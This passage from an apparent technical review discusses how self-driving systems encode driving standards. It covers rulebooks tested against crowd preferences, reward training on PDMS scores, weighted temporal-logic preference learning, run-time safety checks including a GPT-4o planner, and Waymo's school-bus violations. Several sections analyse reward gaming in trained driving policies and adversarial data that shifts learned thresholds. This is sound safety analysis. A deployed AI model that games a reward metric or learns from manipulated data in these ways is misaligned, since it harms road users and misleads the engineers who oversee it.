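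Chang and colleagues used this dataset to test the 19-rule rulebook in ScenicRules. Two rules forbid collisions, one with vehicles and one with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Eight concern collision risk: time to collision, clearance on various sides, and slowing down for a vulnerable person nearby. Five cover the drivable area, the correct side of the road, the speed limit, keeping to a lane and staying near its center. The last four cover progress and three measures of comfort.

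Nineteen rules allow more than 10³⁵ possible priority orders, so Chang and colleagues sorted them into seven groups and ranked the groups:

| Priority | Group | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety-critical | Prevent direct harm to road users |
| 2 | Road compliance | Respect the structure of the road |
| 3 | Safety-enhancing | Make traffic safer and smoother, even where breaking a rule causes no immediate danger |
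| 4 | Social interpretability | Make the car predictable to others |
| 5 | Precautionary | Reduce risks that may arise later |
| Lowest | Progress; passenger comfort | Reach the destination; ride smoothly |

They left the last two groups out of the test because of dataset limitations. With the other five, the rulebook agreed with the crowd on 80.9% of pairs, without being fitted to the crowd's answers. A random forest, which combines many decision trees fitted to such answers, reached 82.3%. Helou and colleagues' rulebook, combined with a fitted decision tree, reached 78.4%. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated tests. Adjusting the thresholds in the rules, such as the minimum clearance, raised the new rulebook's agreement to 81.8%.

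The median annotator matched the crowd's overall preference about 84% of the time, so the rulebook did nearly as well as a typical annotator. This is good evidence that written priorities can capture much of what people want from a car, at least when progress and comfort are not involved.

Chang and colleagues then let the order of the groups vary from one scenario to another, always keeping the safety-critical rules on top. Agreement rose to 85.1% when they swapped only neighbouring groups and to 86.0% when they allowed any order. They report no test on held-out answers, so these figures don't measure how well the rulebook would predict new preferences. Even with the best of the 24 possible orders of the four groups chosen for each scenario, the rulebook got 14% of the pairs wrong. Some of these errors reflect disagreement among the annotators, and fixing the rest would require different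 rules or finer distinctions than the groups allow.

### Rewording a rule

The exact definition of a rule can matter as much as its priority. Chang and colleagues tried three alternative definitions, one at a time:

| Change | Agreement | Pairs with a new preference | Pairs decided by a different rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | – | – |
| Add up all clearance violations instead of taking the worst | 80.9% | 6 | 1 |
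| Sort nearby vehicles into front, left and right by the car's heading instead of its future path | 81.6% | 23 | 251 |
| Require only the car's center, not its whole body, to be on the correct side of the road | 79.0% | 69 | 171 |

The last change lets a car straddle the center line without breaking the rule, as long as the car's center stays on the right side. A driver edging around a truck could then comply fully instead of committing a violation.

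Changing how vehicles are sorted altered the preferred trajectory in only 23 pairs, but it changed which rule decided the outcome in 251. Two rulebooks can therefore agree with people equally often for quite different reasons, and they may prefer different trajectories in scenes that the dataset doesn't contain.

### Pedestrians who come too close

In one scenario, several pedestrians walk close to the car. The default rulebook ranks clearance above predictability, so it favors evasive manoeuvres such as a lane change. Most annotators wanted the car to stay on course. The fitted order for this scenario puts predictability first, so it also favors staying on course.

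Chang and colleagues think the annotators were responding to responsibility, because the pedestrians, not the car, had reduced the clearance. They suggest that rules should distinguish between violations the car starts and those others start. That would be a milder use of fault than ranking blameless collisions below blameworthy ones, because nobody gets hit here. But the annotators may simply have thought that a sudden swerve near pedestrians was dangerous. Swapping two groups of rules reproduces their preference but doesn't show which explanation is right, and the two explanations lead to different rules. If fault is what matters, a car could hold its course whenever somebody else closes the gap, but if the swerve is the problem, the car should perhaps slow down instead.

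### Why agreement was 41% in one test and 81% in another

Neither team tested its standard on the other's pairs, and the pairs are very different, so these results do not show that rulebooks are twice as good as weighted scores. The DriveCritic set excludes almost everything that EPDMS handles well. Both trajectories in a pair avoid collisions, stay on the road and obey the lights, so only the disputed terms can distinguish them. The Reasonable Crowd predates the ScenicRules rulebook by several years, so nobody could have chosen its pairs to expose that rulebook's mistakes.

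Chang and colleagues also had to leave out progress, so their rulebook was not tested on the hardest comparisons. They argue that including progress would not have hurt because it has the lowest priority. But every DriveCritic pair involves progress, and the annotator usually approved when a human left the lane center to keep moving. A rulebook that always ranks lane keeping above progress would get many of these pairs wrong, as EPDMS does.

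Finally, the judges differ. The DriveCritic labels contain one researcher's quirks, whereas a crowd's overall preference smooths out such quirks. A fair comparison would run EPDMS, a full rulebook and a trained evaluator on the same randomly chosen pairs, with several annotators judging each pair.

### Training on a score

An imperfect score does more harm as a training target than as an evaluation metric, because training pushes the policy toward trajectories that raise the score. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HAD*, argue that a single total is too coarse a training target and can lead to reward gaming. For example, if progress and lane keeping have equal weights, a trajectory with no progress and perfect lane keeping gets the same EPDMS as one with perfect progress and no lane keeping, so the policy can't learn from the total which fault to correct.

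Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReward*, provide evidence of what a total can hide. They trained the same imitation-based policy with three different rewards. The first was PDMS, computed by the usual formula. The second was a learned model that predicts PDMS from a front camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, the navigation command and the proposed trajectory. The third added two of the learned model's other outputs to the formula: whether the trajectory follows the navigation command and whether it is legal. They then tested the policies on Bench2Drive, a set of simulated routes:

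| Reward in training | Driving score | Routes completed successfully | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Learned copy of PDMS | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Hand-written PDMS | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Hand-written PDMS and learned additions | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

Every reward improved the driving score, and the combination did best. Comfort moved in the opposite direction, falling by almost three-quarters. PDMS includes a comfort term, but Chen and colleagues mention that nearly all the trajectories in their dataset get full marks for it. Because the term hardly varies, it provides little training signal, so the policy could become much rougher by Bench2Drive's measure while losing little or no reward. This is consistent with reward gaming, although the researchers did not test whether the policies gave up comfort to gain points elsewhere.

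The learned additions fill two gaps in PDMS. It has no term for red lights, and a car that ignores an instruction to take a side road can still score well if it carries on safely. The new legality score is 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise, with no exception for crossing the line to pass a stopped truck.

The experiment involves almost no human judgement. The learned model imitates a formula, PDMS, and its legality labels come from a larger language model, so the experiment doesn't show what a reward based on people's ratings would do. The model was a weaker training signal than PDMS, but it is useful where developers lack the maps and object positions that PDMS needs. It was much less useful for choosing among finished plans. When another planner proposed four trajectories per scene, perfect choices would have raised its average PDMS from 90.3 to 93.0,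 but the learned model's choices raised it only to 90.5.

Yao and colleagues try to prevent gaming by comparing the trajectories in a group separately on each measure during training. A separate output of the network learns from each comparison. The system scored 2.3 points higher than the previous best on EPDMS, but a higher EPDMS can't show that a policy has stopped gaming EPDMS. Its result in HUGSIM, a separate simulator where the car carries out its plans, is better evidence. The system covered 47.5% of the route on average there, 4.9 points more than the previous best. The team also changed how the system generates trajectories, so only part of that gain may come from separating the measures. Fixed weights still combine the measures when the car chooses its final trajectory.

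## Learned driving inside written limits

Developers can use written rules to set the outer limits of a car's driving and have the car learn the rest from recordings or human preferences. Some of these combinations guarantee that bad training data can't make the car prefer an illegal trajectory to a legal one, while others only make illegal driving less likely.

### Learned thresholds under fixed priorities

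Censi and colleagues write a rulebook's human-safety rules as formulas and suggest learning some of its lower-priority rules from observed driving. For example, engineers could fit the minimum clearance from an obstacle, *C*, to local recordings so that the car matches the local driving culture. Censi and colleagues write that, because the safety rules take priority, the car can adapt "without ever compromising safety, not even with adversarial data", meaning data manipulated to make the car misbehave.

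A lower rule only breaks ties between trajectories that score equally on the higher rules. Someone who corrupts that rule's data can therefore change which of the tied trajectories the car chooses, but can't make it accept a worse violation of a higher rule.

Suppose the top rule forbids collisions, the next measures how far the car's gap falls short of *C*, and the last ranks shorter paths higher. The car can pass a cyclist with a gap of 1.5 metres or take a slightly shorter path with a gap of 20 centimetres.

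| Learned threshold *C* | Shortfall with the wide gap | Shortfall with the narrow gap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0 | 0.8 m | Wide gap |
| 0.1 m, after manipulation | 0 | 0 | Narrow gap, because the path is shorter |

The guarantee covers only what the top rules define as safety. Neither trajectory hits the cyclist, so the claim is literally true, but few people would call a 20-centimetre gap safe, and a small error in measuring the cyclist's position could cause a collision. Engineers can fix this by adding a set minimum gap to the top rules, so that learning can widen the gap but never narrow it below the minimum. Even the 35 centimetres that RSS required between two cars driving straight ahead would rule out the 20-centimetre pass.

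Manipulation that raised the clearance threshold to five metres would do a different kind of harm. Every way past a parked van would be a violation, and if clearance outranks lane keeping, the car would swing far into the oncoming lane to reduce the violation. Censi and colleagues did not test their claim, since none of their three planning experiments used a learned threshold.

### Preferences that cannot outvote a rule

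Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, build the limit into the reward itself. Engineers write a traffic rule in STL, and the program learns a positive weight for each part of the formula and each moment in time. When a formula requires two things at once, ordinary robustness is the smaller of the two margins, *r*₁ and *r*₂. The weighted version is

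min(*w*₁*r*₁, *w*₂*r*₂)

Multiplying by a positive weight doesn't change a number's sign, so whatever positive weights the program learns, a trajectory scores above zero if it obeys the formula and below zero if it breaks it.

In this invented example, a car has to leave a minimum gap beside a cyclist and stay under a speed limit. The gap margin is in metres and the speed margin is in metres per second.

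| Trajectory | Gap margin | Speed margin | Score, weights 1 and 1 | Score, weights 0.2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| D, too close | −0.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| E, too fast | 1.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

A passenger who wants more room around the cyclist prefers B to A, and the weights in the last column fit that preference. Both legal trajectories still rank above both illegal ones, as the proof requires. But the new weights also reverse the order of D and E. If an obstacle leaves the car with no legal option, it will now come half a metre too close to the cyclist instead of exceeding the speed limit by less than 1 km/h, even though the passenger wanted a wider gap. The proof does not cover choices between violations, so a planner would need something like a rulebook for those.

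Karagulle and colleagues tested the method with eight people aged 25 to 35, using a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. For each scene, they simulated 100 trajectories that obeyed the rule and asked every participant to compare 50 pairs. The program tried 1,000 random sets of weights on 35 of the pairs, kept a set that fitted well, and used it to predict preferences in the other 15. The researchers compared the method with a Bradley–Terry reward and a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting examples into classes.

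| Method | Correct predictions, stop sign | Correct predictions, crossing | Chose the legal trajectory over an illegal one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL | 77.0% | 91.4% | 100% |
| Bradley–Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% | 40% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% | 31% |

The formula therefore did not reduce accuracy. The last column comes from one participant's answers and 100 simulated violations of the stop-sign rule. This test is slightly unfair to the other two methods, which had been given no examples of violations and scored trajectories mostly by the frequencies in their motion. With 50 examples that ranked legal driving above illegal driving, their results rose to 87% and 100%. Still, neither method guarantees the same result on the next pair, while weighted STL reaches 100% by construction.

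The participants saw only legal trajectories, so nobody could choose a rolling stop. If someone had, no set of weights could fit that answer, and the program would fit as many of the other answers as it could. Inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, would learn to roll through stops if nine in ten drivers did. Fixing the rules in this way also means that passenger complaints, however many, cannot correct an error in the formula.

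Random sampling may miss the best weights. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) compute them exactly. They first remove the parts of the formula that can't affect a trajectory's score, then take logarithms to turn the products of weights and margins into sums that standard optimization software can handle. The sign guarantee still holds. They tested the method on a simple robot-navigation task and Formula 1 race data, so its value on ordinary roads is still untested.

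### Written rules as a training signal

Many end-to-end models use written rules only during training. In *DriveDPO*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to distinguish safe trajectories from those that only look human. When a driver brakes hard for a stopped car, a typical imitation loss penalizes a plan that stops two metres early as much as one that stops two metres late, even though only the late stop could cause a crash.

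Their model chooses from 8,192 fixed trajectories distilled from human driving. In the first stage of training, each trajectory gets a target probability proportional to

PDMS × exp(−0.1*D*)

where *D* is its distance from what the human driver did. A trajectory at distance 2 with a PDMS of 0.3 gets 0.25 on this scale, and one at distance 8 with a PDMS of 0.9 gets 0.40, so the model learns to favor the safer one although it looks less human. A PDMS of zero makes the target zero.

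The second stage is direct preference optimization. The program draws 1,024 trajectories from the model and takes the one with the highest target as the preferred example. For the rejected example, it takes the most human-looking trajectory with a PDMS below 0.3, because an absurd trajectory would be too easy to reject to teach the model much. The final PDMS was 90.0 with these human-looking failures and 89.3 when the worst trajectory was used instead.

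| Training | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the human only | 97.6 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| PDMS only | 95.3 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| Both, then preference pairs | 98.5 | 84.3 | 90.0 |

The model trained on the written score alone made more progress and had more collisions than the one trained only on human driving. Human examples evidently supplied some caution that the formula lacks. However, PDMS is both the training target and the main test. On Bench2Drive, where the model has to carry out its plans, it successfully completed 30.6% of routes. Its comfort score was 26.8, well below the 43.6 and 46.0 of two older models trained by imitation. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed weighted score can't capture every risk.

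Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, use parts of the British Highway Code as a reward. They wrote three checks, on adapting speed to conditions, keeping a safe distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists at certain junctions and crossings. A vision-language model reports facts such as a wet road or a waiting pedestrian, and a logic program works out which rules apply. A simple model of the car's motion then projects each proposed command a short way ahead. The reward for a command is

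average rule score + 0.05 × share of rules passed − squared distance from the expert's command

Each applicable rule scores 1 if the command passes and −1 if it fails. If two rules apply, a command that passes both but differs from the expert's by 0.5 earns 1 + 0.05 − 0.25 = 0.8. A perfect copy of an expert who breaks one of the rules earns only 0.025, so the scoring strongly favors departing from the expert in that case. The expert was a rule-based program driving in the CARLA simulator, so this experiment, like TakeAD's, contains no human driving.

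The best version passed 97.6% of checks, up from 92.9% after imitation training. On icy roads, compliance with the speed rule rose from 43.6% to 100%. Compliance with the rule on giving way rose from 0% to 100% of applicable test frames. Following distance hardly improved, and the retrained model still broke that rule in about one applicable frame in ten.

These gains are less impressive than they look. The car only has to begin slowing down to pass the give-way check. The imitation-trained model was also a weak starting point, with an average throttle error of 47% of the full range. Retraining cut this to 19%, so better imitation may explain some of the improvement in compliance. When Dagda and colleagues left the give-way rule out of the reward, violations of it rose from zero to 6.1%. But they also rose to 5.4% when only the speed rule was missing, which makes it hard to tell what each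 rule contributed. The tests compared the model's commands with recorded frames, so the model never drove a car, even in simulation.

Neither project's trained network checks its output against the rules, so it can output a forbidden trajectory if that trajectory comes out as the most probable. Even after safety training, DriveDPO planned to leave the drivable area in about 2% of test scenes, and the Highway Code model failed 2.4% of its checks. Those rates apply to scenes much like the training data and could be higher elsewhere. Yang and colleagues classify methods that check or select a finished trajectory separately, because these methods act on what the network proposes without changing the network.

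### A check before the car moves

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a check of this kind. It aims for "legal safety", meaning the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. The check works with any planner, learned or not.

The check uses reachability analysis, which computes every position that a road user could occupy at each future moment. For example, suppose a car ahead is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². In two seconds it will be between 24 and 46 metres further on, and a plan must keep clear of that whole stretch. RSS calculates a similar worst case with a formula for each type of encounter, while reachability analysis can handle an irregular junction without a new formula.

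The Technical University of Munich's *Security software for autonomous vehicles* says the software looks three to six seconds ahead. To keep the calculation fast, it uses simplified models of road users that can move more freely than real ones, so the computed areas include everywhere a real car or pedestrian could be. The car may follow a route only if the route has no foreseeable collision and an emergency manoeuvre is available from it. If the next plan fails this check, the car can still use the emergency manoeuvre from the last plan that passed.

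Pek and colleagues tested the check in scenarios recorded in real traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories, even when the planner was unaware of other road users. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how well the planner was trained. *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* reports demonstrations of such a check on a real vehicle.

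*SanDRA* applies the idea to a language model. GPT-4o receives a description of the scene and ranks three manoeuvres, such as slowing down in the current lane. Software turns each manoeuvre into a temporal-logic formula and tests whether any collision-free trajectory satisfies it. The car uses the highest-ranked manoeuvre that passes, or a fallback if none does.

In one example, a car instructed to "drive faster" approaches a junction. GPT-4o's first two suggestions, both involving a move to the right lane, fail because of the vehicle ahead. The third, slowing down in lane, avoids a collision but fails when the check includes traffic rules. The car is already too close to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, which another rule forbids. The car falls back on braking to a standstill, which is legal only because the formula counts the fallback as a justification for abrupt braking.

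The researchers also ran 30 six-second simulations for each version of the system on a crowded four-lane highway:

| System | Runs without a collision | Distance in completed runs | Time in fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without this check | 53% | 95 m | – |
| Check against others' likely movements | 73% | 94 m | 7% |
| The same, with traffic rules | 97% | 68 m | 25% |
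| Check against all assumed movements | 100% | 89 m | 7% |
| The same, with traffic rules | 100% | 70 m | 27% |

When only the likely movements of other vehicles were considered, some runs reached a state with no safe manoeuvre left, and the fallback also failed. Considering all assumed movements prevented every collision and reduced the distance driven only slightly. Thirty runs of six seconds total only three minutes of driving, so the proof behind the method is a better reason for confidence than these results. The proof holds as long as other vehicles stay within the assumed limits.

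The check took 0.03 seconds on average. GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds to answer, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 111 metres. A much smaller model running locally took 0.67 seconds.

### What a check misses and what it changes

All these limits apply to the road as the software perceives it. If the cameras miss a pedestrian, the reachable area for that pedestrian is empty, and a plan to drive straight through them passes the check. Weighted STL and rulebooks have the same problem, because a rule about pedestrians has no effect when none are detected. Allowing for measurement error helps when a pedestrian is half a metre from the reported position, but not when the system never detected them. Using the same perception software for the planner and the check makes this worse, since both then miss the same objects.

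A check that intervenes often also ends up doing much of the driving. With traffic rules included, *SanDRA*'s car spent about a quarter of its time in fallback and covered roughly a quarter less distance than DiLu's. Part of this is an artefact of the test, because most runs began with the car too close to the one ahead. But a learned planner may also cope badly after an intervention, since recordings of ordinary driving contain few moments just after an emergency stop. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024) propose a gentler response, checking whether the software can repair an illegal trajectory instead of planning a new one from scratch, and tested it in simulators and in the real world.

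The fallback can itself be dangerous. Legal safety means that the car won't cause a crash, but it can still be in one. If the car brakes hard without warning, a driver following too closely may hit it and hurt its passengers, even though the check worked as intended. The guarantee also doesn't cover a crash with a driver who runs a red light, because it applies only when others obey the rules.

Stopping is not always safe either. A car that stops halfway past the stopped truck blocks the oncoming lane. The check can therefore approve the pass only if it verifies that at every moment the car could either finish passing or drop back behind the truck in time. If a bend hides the road, the check can't verify this, and the car waits. A checked car can still have a poor record of obeying traffic rules. With all assumed movements and the traffic rules included in the check, *SanDRA*'s car was free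 of both collisions and violations for only 21 of the 30 steps in an average run, compared with 8 for DiLu.

### What the companies describe

Waymo's design is the closest to a run-time check among those the companies have made public. Waymo describes its onboard checking layer as AI-based, so a proof like the one behind legal safety would cover only the parts written as formulas.

NVIDIA runs its end-to-end model alongside a safety-certified system that has its own perception and planning. This is the most direct way to deal with missed objects, provided the two systems don't miss the same ones. Mobileye designed RSS so that software could check every command from any planner, including a learned one. To deal with perception errors, the company proposed a majority vote among three sensing systems. Both companies rely on their systems being independent, which is much harder to measure than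 to design for.

Tesla relies the most on learning. Ashok Elluswamy's account of its network leaves open whether its cars also have written limits. But a standard that exists only in the training data makes bad driving less likely without guaranteeing against it, as does DriveDPO's score.

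## Traffic violations by deployed vehicles and what they reveal

Every American state forbids drivers from passing a stopped school bus while its stop arm is out. The rule is short, requires little judgement and protects children who may step out from behind the bus. Waymo's cars broke it repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. The resulting investigations produced an unusually detailed public record, including Waymo's explanation of what went wrong.

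### Waymo and the school buses

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and past the extended stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on October 17. NHTSA estimated the fleet at 2,000 cars. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

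Waymo had also noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its engineers identified a fault in October, and the company installed a correction in stages between November 5 and 17. On December 10, it formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, all of which it had already updated. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations, the last from November 14, and to no collisions.

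The Austin school district, whose buses have cameras that record passing cars, had counted more violations. Its lawyers reported 19 by November 20 in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025). Five happened after Waymo said in a November 5 letter that updates were in place, although some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update. In one case, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

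The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road at the start and end of the school day. Topka (2025), writing for NHTSA in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo issued the recall but kept its cars running. The company believed the software update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

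Waymo vehicles continued to pass school buses illegally in Austin. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the most recent violations to December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12, by which time the district's total was 24. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports another on March 25, 2026. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026).

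In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. NHTSA has not concluded that the update failed and still has to establish what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that the agency is keeping the total number of incidents confidential and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

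Austin's figures are hard to reconcile with that majority. At least 14 of the district's violations happened before the update began, and its reports up to March could include about a dozen at most from after the update was complete. Either NHTSA knows of later incidents that are not public, or it left out some of the early ones. It may have left some out, since Bot Mutiny found only eight Austin citations in the agency's filing.

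### Twenty-four violations among seven thousand

Human drivers illegally pass Austin's school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo's 24 violations are far fewer, but its cars make up a small part of the city's traffic. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly calculated that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, while Waymo claimed to be better than them.

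We can't calculate Waymo's failure rate because we don't know how often its cars meet a stopped bus. The 24 violations in Austin would be a failure rate of 2.4% if the cars had met 1,000 stopped buses there, but 0.024% if they had met 100,000. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for this figure for every vehicle.

Repeat violations are also different when software is driving. Austin's school police told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of the people who received a citation in the first semester did not get a second one. A citation may persuade a person to be more careful, but Waymo's cars will repeat a fault until the company's engineers correct it, and every car with the same software may have the same fault.

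### Why a car might pass the bus

The same violation can have several causes, and video from the bus will rarely distinguish them. The car's own records can do much better.

| Possible cause | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| The software did not recognise the bus or its signals | No bus in the perception data, or a bus with its lights off and its arm folded |
| A rule or an exception was missing | Correct perception, but no duty to stop in one kind of scene, such as an approach from a side street |
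| A threshold was wrong | A correct rule that stops applying too early, for example after a fixed wait |
| Human examples were scarce or bad | Correct perception, a high learned score for passing, and training data with few stopped buses or many drivers who passed them |
| Another goal outweighed the rule | A recognised duty to stop, but a better total score for driving on |

NHTSA asked Waymo for much of this. It requested video from at least 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after, along with the car's planned paths and its predictions of what other road users would do. If these don't explain the car's decision, Waymo must add views of whatever else influenced it. The agency also asked for the software version in each incident, relevant design changes since March 2020 and recordings of any remote assistance. It didn't ask specifically for training examples in any of its 12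 requests, so bad or scarce examples would be the hardest cause for it to confirm.

The last explanation in the table is Waymo's account of the recalled fault. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could treat the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. The feature already existed, but Waymo says it caused the violations only after a software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions.

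A new prediction method can lead to a violation even if nobody changes a traffic rule. Suppose a car loses 50 points for passing the bus and 80*q* points for waiting, where *q* is the estimated probability that it is blocking a priority vehicle. If *q* is 0.1, the penalty for waiting is 8 points, so the car waits. If the new method estimates *q* at 0.7 in the same scene, the penalty for waiting is 56 points, so the car passes the bus.

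Waymo's report leaves open whether its software adds up penalties in this way. A rulebook with its priorities in the wrong order, or a trained network, could produce the same behavior. The violation therefore doesn't show whether Waymo's standard of good driving was hand-written or learned.

Before the cause was clear to him, Koopman, a safety researcher, reasoned that if the fault was old, Waymo should have found it earlier, and if it was new, the safe miles driven by earlier software were weak evidence of how the new software would behave around school buses. Waymo's account suggests that the fault was new, at least for the violations it covers.

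The software fault probably doesn't explain all the violations. Waymo dates the first known event to September 22, but Atlanta's count goes back to May and Austin's to the first week of classes in August. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, while Austin alone had recorded 19 violations. The fault made cars set off too early after they had stopped or begun to stop, but Austin's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that some cars did not stop at all. These differences suggest a second cause, though nobody outside the investigations can match each violation to a software version.

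The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, gives its preliminary findings on the January 12 violation in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. According to School Bus Fleet, Waymo's chief safety officer has testified that the company uses remote operators when a car cannot determine how to handle a situation.

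The car's question suggests that its software could not reliably determine whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant then wrongly indicated that they were off, so the car no longer had a reason to wait. This is closest to a recognition failure, but a person made the final error. A log that recorded only that the car had classified the signals as off would omit the assistant's mistake. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

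Five other vehicles passed the bus at that stop. Recordings of such traffic would be poor training examples, and they would be easy to collect. A 2025 survey cited by School Bus Fleet estimated that drivers illegally pass school buses about 39.3 million times in a year. Koopman writes that he would expect end-to-end learning to have trouble with rare situations that have their own rules, but he declines to name it as the root cause here. The public evidence doesn't connect any of Waymo's violations to human examples or to a wrong threshold, and it doesn't explain the three violations in December or the one in March.

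### Tesla's rolling stops and school zones

Tesla's recall of early 2022 is a rare case in which the cause of the violations was never in doubt. Tesla had added a feature to its driver-assistance software that let a car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph under certain conditions, including good visibility, a speed limit of no more than 30 mph, and no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. The recall covered nearly 54,000 cars, and Tesla switched the feature off with a software update.

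An observer could not have distinguished Tesla's hand-written rolling-stop feature from a habit that a network had copied from human drivers. The hand-written behavior was still illegal, but it was easier to diagnose and fix because Tesla's engineers had specified when the car should do it.

The cause is much less clear in a newer case. In October 2026, NHTSA said it was evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast in active school zones. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reports that the petition includes video of several incidents and that the evaluation covers about 1,000 Cybercab and Model Y vehicles. The agency had not decided whether to open a full investigation.

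If the claim is right, the cars may have missed the signs, lacked data on the hours when the lower limit applies, used a margin above the limit, or learned from drivers who speed. Records of the limit the software was using would narrow this down. If the software had the limit as 35 mph in a 20 mph zone, the fault lies in perception or map data. A car that drove at 30 mph even though its software had the correct limit has a fault in how it weighs or applies the rule.

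In October 2025, NHTSA opened a far larger inquiry into the driver-assistance software that Tesla calls Full Self-Driving. It covered about 2.9 million cars and began with 58 reports of traffic violations, including cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. Tesla requires a person to supervise this software, so each case also raises the question of whether the driver had enough warning to intervene. NHTSA had already contacted Tesla for more information about early incidents involving its robotaxis. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025) describes a video from the service's first day in Austin in which a car abandoned a left turn and drove into an oncoming lane.

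The existence of these two inquiries does not show that Tesla's cars break the law more often than Waymo's cars or human drivers do. The two fleets differ greatly in size and in where and how they drive. Austin's bus cameras also make one kind of violation unusually easy to detect.

### Editing a rule or retraining a network

With the invented score, an engineer could fix the fault by raising the penalty for passing the bus from 50 to 100. Anyone who can read the formula can confirm that the car would then wait whatever the prediction method estimates, because the penalty for waiting never exceeds 80.

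Waymo says its updated software no longer prioritizes clearing the way for another vehicle over staying stopped for a school bus. It does not say whether its engineers edited a rule, retrained a network or did both, and the update also changed other parts of the cars' behavior around school buses.

Correcting the priority helps only when the software registers that the bus's signals are on. On January 12, the remote assistant told the car they were off, so even a perfect ranking of the two goals would not have kept it waiting. This is one way violations could continue even if a repair worked as intended.

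Editing a rule can also cause new faults. If an ambulance comes up behind a car that is waiting for a school bus, the stronger rule may stop the car from moving aside. If a bus breaks down with its stop arm out, the car may wait until someone intervenes. An engineer can add exceptions for both cases, but each exception gives the car another way to pass a bus when it shouldn't. The advantage of written rules is that engineers can check the text for such conflicts before releasing a change.

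Retraining is a better remedy when the software misreads the signals. In early December 2025, the Austin district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had collected data on various light patterns and conditions. Hafezizadeh said that two or three more violations followed. Waymo has not said when, or whether, it installed software trained on the data, so these later violations don't show that the data was useless.

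Training on more examples can teach a network to recognise an unfamiliar arrangement of lights, which changing priorities can't do. But retraining changes parameters that the network also uses in other scenes. A network that becomes better at spotting active school buses may start to stop for parked buses with their hazard lights on. Engineers can't find such side effects by reading the new parameters, so they have to retest the car in many situations, including ones unrelated to school buses.

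By Waymo's account, a change to prediction in its August 2025 release upset the balance between two goals that had not conflicted in this way before. Waymo's tests evidently missed the fault before the release reached the fleet. Testing the prediction component alone would probably not have revealed it, since the predictions did harm only when the planner used them beside a stopped bus. Editing a rule could cause a similar fault if another part of the software depends on the old rule.

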